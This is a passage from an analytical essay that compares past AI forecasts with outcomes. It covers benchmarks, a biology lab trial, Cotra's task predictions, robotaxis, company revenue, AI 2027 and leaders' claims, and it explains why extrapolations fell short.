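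AI did help with some steps. People who had it were more successful at keeping human cells alive (69% against 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), and they succeeded about six days sooner. AI was less helpful for choosing pieces of DNA to join, because the models often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

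These results apply to beginners using models from mid-2025. After seeing them, the forecasters lowered their expectations, predicting that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because models have improved a great deal since the trial, but the trial would have to be repeated to find out.

### Everyday and creative tasks

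Few people have made precise forecasts about ordinary tasks, because success is hard to define. Ajeya Cotra tried in January 2026. In each of five categories, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence published her predictions and her 13 August assessment of them (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), which she made with help from two AI models.

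| Category | Task given 80% | By August | Task given 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
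| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Organizing events | Plan a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 | Not close |

Cotra's probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. Four were done, or close to it, with more than four months left. That puts AI slightly ahead of her forecast, though ten predictions are too few to prove much. Her impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In January, people whose judgment she respects had told her the forecasts were probably too optimistic.

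AI was furthest ahead of forecasts in mathematics, where several systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. Whether AI also beat Cotra's prediction about a journal paper is a matter of interpretation. AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions by August, but some people doubted that an agent could explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra counted the prediction as beaten in spirit, since it was mainly about the mathematics.

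Game playing also improved quickly. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after several months of play, and in June a newer model, Claude Fable, finished the related game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But AI agents using software built specially for Slay the Spire, a card game that demands long-term planning, won only six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 they played two levels higher.

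Organizing a wedding was the clearest case of a task AI still couldn't do. An organizer has to bargain with caterers, keep track of guests who change their minds, and notice when an arrangement has gone wrong. Cotra thinks AI agents are too unreliable, and their judgment too poor, for a project of that size. Couples would pay for an AI wedding organizer, so she expects she would have heard if one worked.

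Even this list may make AI look more capable than it is. Cotra chose tasks partly because she could specify them in a sentence or two, and she points out that such tasks are easier than average for AI. Much of a manager's or a nurse's work would be hard to describe so briefly.

### Robots, driverless cars and other late arrivals

Forecasts about machines that move in the physical world have often been too high. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021, but the service never opened. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, in a single city and with an employee in each car.

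Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and now carries passengers in several American cities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects about 20% of rideshare trips to be autonomous by 2030, according to Aigazine. Ford and Tesla had a commercial interest in sounding confident, so their promises are weaker evidence of forecasters' errors than a survey would be.

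The 2016 survey of AI researchers provides fairer evidence. The median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. No robot could do this when Alexander checked the results in 2023. By 2022, researchers had already moved that date to 2027. They had also moved the date for a robot to beat the best human runners over five kilometers from 2026 to 2032.

In 2016, the researchers expected machines to be able to fold laundry about 45 years before they could prove publishable theorems. Machines proved such theorems in 2026, 40 years earlier than forecast, but by 2023 they had already missed the forecast date for laundry. The researchers may have assumed that tasks people find easy, such as folding a shirt, would be easy for machines too, and that tasks people find hard would be hard for them.

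However, some of the tasks that came late don't require a body. The same researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of StarCraft, a strategy game, and Angry Birds, a game about launching birds at buildings, by 2020. They were 90% sure that AI would have won at Angry Birds by 2023, but it hadn't. Telephone banking also came late. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 median forecast and six that came later.

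The 2022 survey was far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers forecast that milestone for 2027.

ChatGPT met five more of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, when the median forecasts for them were still four to ten years away. The largest of these errors was for giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer, which researchers had expected in 2032.

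Alexander also compared the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks with the actual order, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers could barely predict which tasks would come first. They expected Angry Birds soonest, but AI had still not mastered it in 2023. A company that prepares safeguards in the order in which experts expect dangerous abilities to appear could therefore start with the wrong safeguard.

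### Revenue, use and jobs

Superforecasters underestimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. They expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies had passed $100 billion by July. These figures don't support the common assumption that forecasters overestimate how useful AI will be even when they underestimate its test scores.

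Cotra made a similar mistake a year earlier. In December 2024 she forecast $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion, which an acquaintance of hers thought should have been nearer $6.4 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion, the growth she expected would have produced about $24 billion, still too low but with about half the error.

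She forecast $110 billion for the three companies for December 2026, and two of them had nearly reached that total by July. Todd's median forecast was higher, at $225 billion for the leading companies, but Todd thinks this may prove too high.

Forecasters also slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, which was roughly the level when they answered, but the actual share reached 5.7%. The panel's median expert expects 18% by 2030. To get there, use would have to grow by about a quarter each year, much more slowly than it did in 2025.

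Most forecasters were right about the economy as a whole. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there has been none. This was a fairly easy forecast, because national output and employment usually change slowly. The lack of a large effect so far is also weak evidence about later years, since firms may take a long time to reorganize around a new tool.

AI can transform mathematics without a visible effect on GDP. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects uses to follow once people understand the new ideas in the papers, which will take time.

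### Are errors largest where answers can be checked automatically?

The pattern may arise because some tasks, such as mathematics problems, have answers that a computer can check. A company can let a model attempt millions of these problems and reward it for each success, which it can't do for a task like planning a wedding. If forecasters overlook this advantage, their errors should be largest on tasks with automatic checks.

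The forecasts for famous open problems were decades too late, while AI is about as good at wedding planning as Cotra expected. The expert panel's forecasts were also far too low for FrontierMath and competitive programming, where a computer marks the answers. The AI Digest survey's forecast was far too low for Cybench, where each hacking task either succeeds or fails.

Nearly all the benchmarks are marked automatically, so automatic marking cannot explain why forecasts were too low on some and too high on others. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where software tests decide whether a model has fixed a bug. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. AI also succeeded at StarCraft and Angry Birds later than forecast, even though both games keep score automatically.

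There are also exceptions where AI beat forecasts even though success depended on human judgment. The researchers' forecast was ten years too late for answering questions with no definite correct answer, which no computer could have marked. Their forecast for high-school history essays, which teachers grade by judgment, was also too late. Revenue, which depends on what millions of customers choose to pay for, grew faster than superforecasters and Cotra expected.

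The laboratory trial shows that being able to check the result isn't enough. Participants who sent in their DNA could find out within a day whether they had assembled it correctly. But each attempt took hours of careful handwork, and knowing that the last attempt failed does little to help a beginner with unsteady hands. By contrast, a model trying to prove a theorem can discard a thousand failed attempts in the time it takes to grow one dish of cells.

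A narrower version of the hypothesis fits better. Forecasts in 2025 and 2026 were most often far too low for tasks where AI could work alone on a computer, retry easily and learn quickly whether it had succeeded. Revenue and SWE-bench Verified remain exceptions. Forecasters also prefer questions with clear answers, so most resolved forecasts concern tasks that a computer can grade, and few concern work such as managing people or repairing a roof. Forecasts about such work could have large errors that no one has recorded.

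For a company planning safeguards, the difference between the virology test and the laboratory trial matters most. A model may pass a written test of dangerous knowledge years before anyone expected, while people who use it for laboratory work, unlike attackers who need only a computer, are still limited by their manual skill, equipment and patience.

In the table below, "too low" means that forecasters expected less progress than occurred, or expected it later.

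| Kind of task | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in about 2054 | Solved in 2026 | Far too low |
| Open-ended writing | AI researchers, 2022: good answers to questions with no definite answer in 2032 | ChatGPT, 2022 | Far too low |
| Biology, written test | Experts and forecasters: AI matches a top virology team after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 | Far too low |
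| Biology, laboratory work | 77 forecasters: 27% of beginners with AI complete the core tasks | 5.2% | Too high |
| Everyday and creative tasks | Cotra, 2026: about five of ten tasks done by December | About four done by mid-August | Slightly too low so far |
| Computer games | AI researchers, 2016: AI beats the best Angry Birds players by 2020 | Not achieved by 2023 | Too high |
| Robots | AI researchers, 2016: a robot folds laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 | Not achieved by 2023 | Too high |
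| Driverless cars | Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 | Far too high |
| Revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Use at work | Panel: AI assists with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Slightly too low |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by 2026 | None so far | About right |

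## Did those who predicted very fast progress predict too much?

Those who predicted very fast progress mostly did predict too much, but they were usually off by months, whereas slower forecasters were often off by years. The boldest forecasts came from two widely read publications and from the heads of AI companies. Few of these forecasts included probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, but many included dates, which can be compared with when the events happened.

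### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates all its programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. The story includes figures for test scores, computing power, revenue and the speed of research, which readers can compare with what actually happens.

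*AI 2027* was never its authors' median forecast. Kokotajlo chose 2027 because he thought it the single most likely year, but his median had already slipped to 2028. The median can fall later than the most likely year because the remaining probability stretches over many later years. His co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that progress would turn out slower about four times in five.

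To grade the story, the authors estimate a "pace of progress" for each figure, where 1 means on schedule. If OpenBrain reaches some level after six months and real companies need eight, the pace is 6/8, or 0.75. Dividing the time the story allows for an event by the pace gives a new date. The story allows 21 months from publication to fully automated programming, which puts it at the start of 2027. At a pace of 0.75 it would take 28 months and arrive in about August 2027, and at 0.6 it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

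*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, found that nearly everything the AI 2027 scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The scenario was only five months old in August, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 5/6 (0.83) of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project judged its own story more harshly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The worst benchmark error was on SWE-bench Verified, which the AI Digest respondents also overestimated. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the leading company's does in the story. However, its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion,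 and most computing power figures were on schedule.

For the 80% time horizon, the pace was 1.04 if METR's results are compared with the authors' forecasting model, or 0.66 if they are compared with the authors' published curve, which contained an error. A strict grader would use 0.66, because readers saw the published curve.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts argued that this component matters most, because in the story AI reaches superintelligence by accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the group had overestimated the speed-up that already existed in April 2025, and that growth since then had been roughly as expected. That explanation is plausible, but the forecast was still wrong, and anyone who trusted it in 2025 would have overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. Nobody can observe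 this speed-up directly, so both the forecast and the grade are based on educated guesses.

The overall grade also depends on how the figures are combined. When the authors averaged by category, they got between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The authors preferred the lower result because they thought the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

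In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, which would put events two to five months behind the story after 16 months. Some of the improvement may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, which would raise the average. It also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which would probably lower the average because most of them had been on schedule.

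In August, AI's speed-up of research was still far behind the story's forecast. The largest error was in a survey measure of how much attention the public pays to AI, which has little bearing on how fast AI improves. The story also had China's government merging its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign that it had. Revenue was well ahead of the forecast. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at about $65 billion.

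### How the authors changed their dates

During 2025 the same authors came to expect advanced AI later, but in 2026 they moved their dates earlier. The table uses medians from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and its later updates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

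| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

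Eli Lifland, who had also forecast in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, moved his date later in July 2025 because his group had corrected errors in its forecasting model and a METR trial had found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Several newspapers then reported that the group had abandoned a confident prediction of 2027. They exaggerated the change by comparing the group's old mode (its most likely year) with its new medians, but the medians had still moved by two to four years.

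The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecast dates moved earlier. Time horizons were growing faster than the authors had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

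Even so, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed widely about when the automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Three months later, progress surprised all of them. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on the component that had scored worst. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

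All the authors now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

This reversal depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's central estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

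None of the milestones in the table has resolved, so nobody can score these dates yet. But between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to the end of 2030, and he has since reversed most of that shift. A company should not schedule a safeguard around a date that the forecaster moves by several years within twelve months. The story's short-range figures have been a much steadier guide.

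### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that seven months later the share at Anthropic itself was probably about half, counting only code that engineers had merged into shared projects. It predicted that Amodei's forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after he made it.

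By January 2026, Fortune (2026) considered Amodei's forecast largely true at Anthropic, mainly because Claude had written almost all of one new product. In most other businesses, AI wrote only 20% to 40% of the code. Anthropic's share filing in October confirmed that Claude now writes 90% of the company's code (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*). Amodei's forecast was therefore between one month and a year early if he meant Anthropic, and much earlier if he meant everyone.

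The table measures each delay from the end of the period the speaker allowed. Most of the statements come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | 90% at Anthropic by September 2026 | 1 to 12 months at Anthropic, longer elsewhere |
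| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not yet true across all kinds of work | 11 months so far |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | AI solved famous open problems in autumn 2026 | More than a year early |

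Musk's prediction is the hardest to judge, because AI now outperforms nearly all mathematicians at some kinds of problem but still can't reliably organize a wedding, which many people can do. In 2025 he strengthened the claim, predicting that AI would "for sure" be "smarter than any human at anything" by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

Todd offers a rule for correcting such statements, which is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18. Amodei's forecast, if it applies only to Anthropic, fits this rule. Schmidt's also fits, since what he predicted would take 12 months took about 14. But the rule allows so much delay that it can hardly fail for Musk's 2024 prediction, which would have until nearly the end of the decade to come true.

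The rule fails for machines in the physical world. In 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis within about 20 months. Tripling that time gives spring 2024, more than a year before Tesla's first paid ride. The rule also fails for OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, which was too cautious. It therefore works best for work done on a computer, though even there results may arrive earlier than forecast.

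*2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated what would happen. One person thought an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. But a few well-known predictions can't represent all bold forecasts. The collection also warns of a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen rarely make striking predictions about next year.

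### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. The essay argues that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and that governments would then treat AI as a matter of national security. A scorecard compiled two years later covered eight of the essay's main predictions and rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as undecided and two as not yet due.

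Aschenbrenner's successful predictions were about inputs and test results. Investment in computing grew even faster than he expected. The combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms grew roughly tenfold a year, as he had projected, and models matched college graduates on tests of office work by 2026. His predictions, like those in *AI 2027*, were most accurate about trends that were already under way when he wrote.

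His clear mistake was expecting freely downloadable models to fade as leading American companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only months behind. The essay's security advice depends on this prediction, because locking up a model protects much less if competitors can download something similar half a year later.

Revenue has partly caught up since the scorecard. Aschenbrenner sketched a single large company with about $100 billion a year in AI revenue around mid-2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed that figure in July, but neither company had passed it alone.

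The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI researchers is still a year away. In mid-2026 no AI had shown that it could carry out a whole AI research project unaided. The AI Futures Project's November forecast makes his date look more likely than it did in mid-2026, but a forecast can't confirm his prediction. The American government has not launched the national AI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028.

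### Do leaders' interests discredit their forecasts?

Company leaders profit when investors believe that powerful AI is near. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, and its business plan depends on AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A forecast of rapid progress from its chief executive also promotes the company to investors.

Amodei's later statements give this objection some force. In autumn 2025 he said that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded that it applied to "many teams". Redwood Research's author thought the correct figure was nearer 50% and concluded that people should not rely on Amodei's offhand statements. He also pointed out that the share of code written by AI overstates its benefit. AI can produce large amounts of low-value code, so engineers at a company where it writes 90% may be less than twice as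 productive as they would be without it.

A forecaster's commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but checking also shows how large the error was. Amodei overstated the current share by about 40 percentage points, and his forecast came true at his own company at most a year late. Researchers and superforecasters, most of whom had much less to gain, underestimated progress in mathematics, and their errors were larger. OpenAI had the same commercial motive as Anthropic and still expected scientific discoveries later than they came.

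Some of the largest claims are still unresolved. In 2025 Anthropic predicted AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was less definite in March 2025. He said he was 70% to 80% confident that such AI would arrive within about two to four years, so his forecast can't be called wrong before 2029.

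### Between the fast and slow forecasts

In 2024 one enthusiast, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025. He was nine months too early, a much smaller error than that of the AI researchers surveyed that December, whose forecast for the first such solution by AI was about 28 years too late.

On benchmarks, the expert panel expected a rise on FrontierMath to take five and a half years. It took less than 15 months, so progress was more than 4 times the forecast pace. For *AI 2027*, progress was between 0.7 and 0.9 times the forecast pace. The usual gap is smaller, because FrontierMath was one of the panel's worst misses and the fast forecasters did badly on SWE-bench Verified. Still, for what AI can do on a computer, events have been much closer to the fast forecasts.

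Forecasters who expected slow progress have been more accurate about how AI changes ordinary workplaces. When AI was writing close to 90% of Anthropic's code, most companies were far from that level, and half of white-collar jobs did not disappear. The exception is AI revenue, which grew faster than either the superforecasters or *AI 2027* predicted.

A planner could therefore start from a fast forecast of a computer-based ability and lengthen the remaining time by 10% to 40%, which assumes progress at 0.9 to 0.7 times the forecast pace. An ability forecast for ten months from now would then be expected in 11 to 14 months. But this correction only works if the pace stays below 1. If METR's November estimate is right, AI's contribution to research is already ahead of the fast schedule.

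## Why do forecasts fall short, and will the next ones?

Many AI forecasts have been too low because forecasters extrapolated past progress incorrectly. Some added a steady number of points to test scores that rise in a curve, and others assumed a pace of progress that ended in 2024. Forecasters can correct both mistakes, and a few had done so by the end of 2025. A general tendency to underestimate AI would justify raising every new forecast, but the evidence for such a tendency is weaker.

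### Test scores rise in a curve

A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. A weak model solves only the easiest, and a small improvement adds few more. Once the model's ability is close to what a typical task requires, an improvement of the same size lets it solve many more. Near the top, only the hardest tasks remain and the score levels off. A chart of scores over time is therefore S-shaped even if models improve at a constant rate.

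Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a formula with this shape to combine several mathematics benchmarks. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal a(θ − b). If ability rises by a constant amount each month, the log-odds therefore rise by a constant amount too.

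Suppose a benchmark score gains one unit of log-odds every six months, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Starting from 2%, the score rises to 5%, 13%, 29%, 53% and 75%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 5% and adds three points every six months will predict a score of 17% after two more years, when it will actually be 75%.

Updating a forecast frequently helps less than one might expect. In the table below, the forecaster assumes each time that the latest half-year's gain will repeat twice in the coming year.

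| Latest score | Gain in the last half-year | Forecast for a year later | Actual score a year later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 11% | 29% | 18 points too low |
| 13% | 8 points | 29% | 53% | 24 points too low |
| 29% | 16 points | 61% | 75% | 14 points too low |
| 53% | 24 points | 101% | 89% | 12 points too high |

The same method gives forecasts that are too low on the bottom half of the curve and too high near the top. At one unit per half-year, a score takes three years to go from 5% to 95%. Real benchmarks climb at least that fast, and according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they tend to saturate within one to three years.

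Todd blames this mistake for some of his own low forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%, and treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two rises are 0.7 and 0.8, and the third is 0.2.

However, the curve explains only part of the largest errors. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected the score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. In log-odds, a scale that straightens the curve, the forecast rise was 0.7 and the actual rise was 2.6, so the forecasters still expected about a quarter of the improvement.

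Forecasters also can't tell from the curve how fast a model will climb it. The AI Digest respondents' median forecasts for 2025 implied a gain of about 1.1 units on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, and almost the same gain on SWE-bench Verified, if measured from o3's score of 71.7%. The actual gains were 2.1 units on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

The curve for SWE-bench Verified is steepest at 50%, which o3 had already passed, though some respondents had reasoned that the benchmark was on the steep part. Flawed questions may also have lowered the ceiling, though Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed. The models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, and its analyst found it slightly puzzling that no single model came closer to 90%.

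### Progress sped up in 2024

Forecasting a score requires a rate of progress as well as the right curve, and the rate changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to these records, then two lines joined at the date that gave the best fit.

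The best estimate of when progress sped up is April 2024 (90% interval: March 2023 to August 2024). The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval: 1.3 to 3.1). Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but from October 2024.

Because there were only seventeen records, Epoch AI redrew the sample 2,000 times to see whether the result depended on a few models. Two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra line. This is good evidence that progress got faster, but weaker evidence that it did so suddenly, because Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve.

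In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked which best predicted the following six months, repeating the test as each new result came in. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

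The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was built from WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their training on that kind of work, which may explain the result, but there was also only about a year of earlier results to compare it with.

Forecasters in early 2025 had seen only a few months of faster progress and couldn't tell whether it would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. For time horizons, the old trend was a doubling every seven months and the new one a doubling every four. Over two years, the old trend multiplies the horizon by 11 and the new one by 64. A forecast that averages the two growth rates multiplies it by 26, a level that models will reach about five months early if the faster trend continues.

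Ajeya Cotra did something similar a year later, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). When she made her forecast in January, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. A doubling every four months would have given nearly 50 hours, which was outside the range she thought most likely.

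Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model. But of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Revenue forecasts fell short for the same reason, even though revenue wasn't following an S-curve. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. According to Epoch AI, it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

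### One wrong input can spoil a long forecast

An error in a forecast's growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, partly by comparison with the brain, and then when companies could afford it. Its median estimate for that date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report's inputs with later data.

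The report came close on spending and chip prices. It was far off on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets companies train an equally good model with less computation. Cotra assumed this would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 14, compared with 59,000 for 200% growth.

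Cotra's main source for that input was a single study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for general intelligence, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on general intelligence. Later research found that methods improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was easy by then. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

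Smaller errors ran in the same direction. With all the errors combined, Cotra's report and a 2023 update to it projected that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting the figures moves the updated model's median from 2043 to 2030. The inputs are already known to be wrong, but nobody can check either date yet because no such AI exists.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If the algorithmic figure had been higher, Cotra might unconsciously have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded respectable. The article's author doubted this because the image study was the only real attempt to measure the figure at the time. The reader replied that Cotra did have room to adjust, since she later changed about five other parts of the model, all of which brought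 her date forward. Social pressure is hard to rule out, but the wrong growth rate explains most of the error without it.

### Caution, hidden models and unpublished scores

Superforecasters tend to start from the status quo, and on most subjects they are right to. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 dramatic changes and only the one about AI happens, their average Brier score is about 0.05, which is excellent even though the AI forecast was badly wrong. A good record on geopolitics can therefore hide a weakness on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included many questions about dramatic changes. In AI, the rate of improvement has been more stable than the level of benchmark scores, so it is better to start by assuming that scores will keep rising.

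Forecasters have also expected delays from obstacles that turned out not to matter. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents would be of little use until models could learn continually on the job or developers found a new design. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed problems. Todd similarly expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, which is partly why his forecast for famous open problems was so low.

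People outside the companies also start from old information. According to the website Globaia, METR's November estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress was higher than Anthropic's own published figure, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an unreleased model three months newer than the public one would be 3.5 points ahead. This lag can explain forecast errors of a few months, but not of years.

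On Cybench, forecasters misjudged what companies would publish. A high score suggests that a model could help with real cyberattacks, so many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting one. Epoch AI based this explanation on the few dozen forecasters who gave reasons, and found that others had not extended the existing trend.

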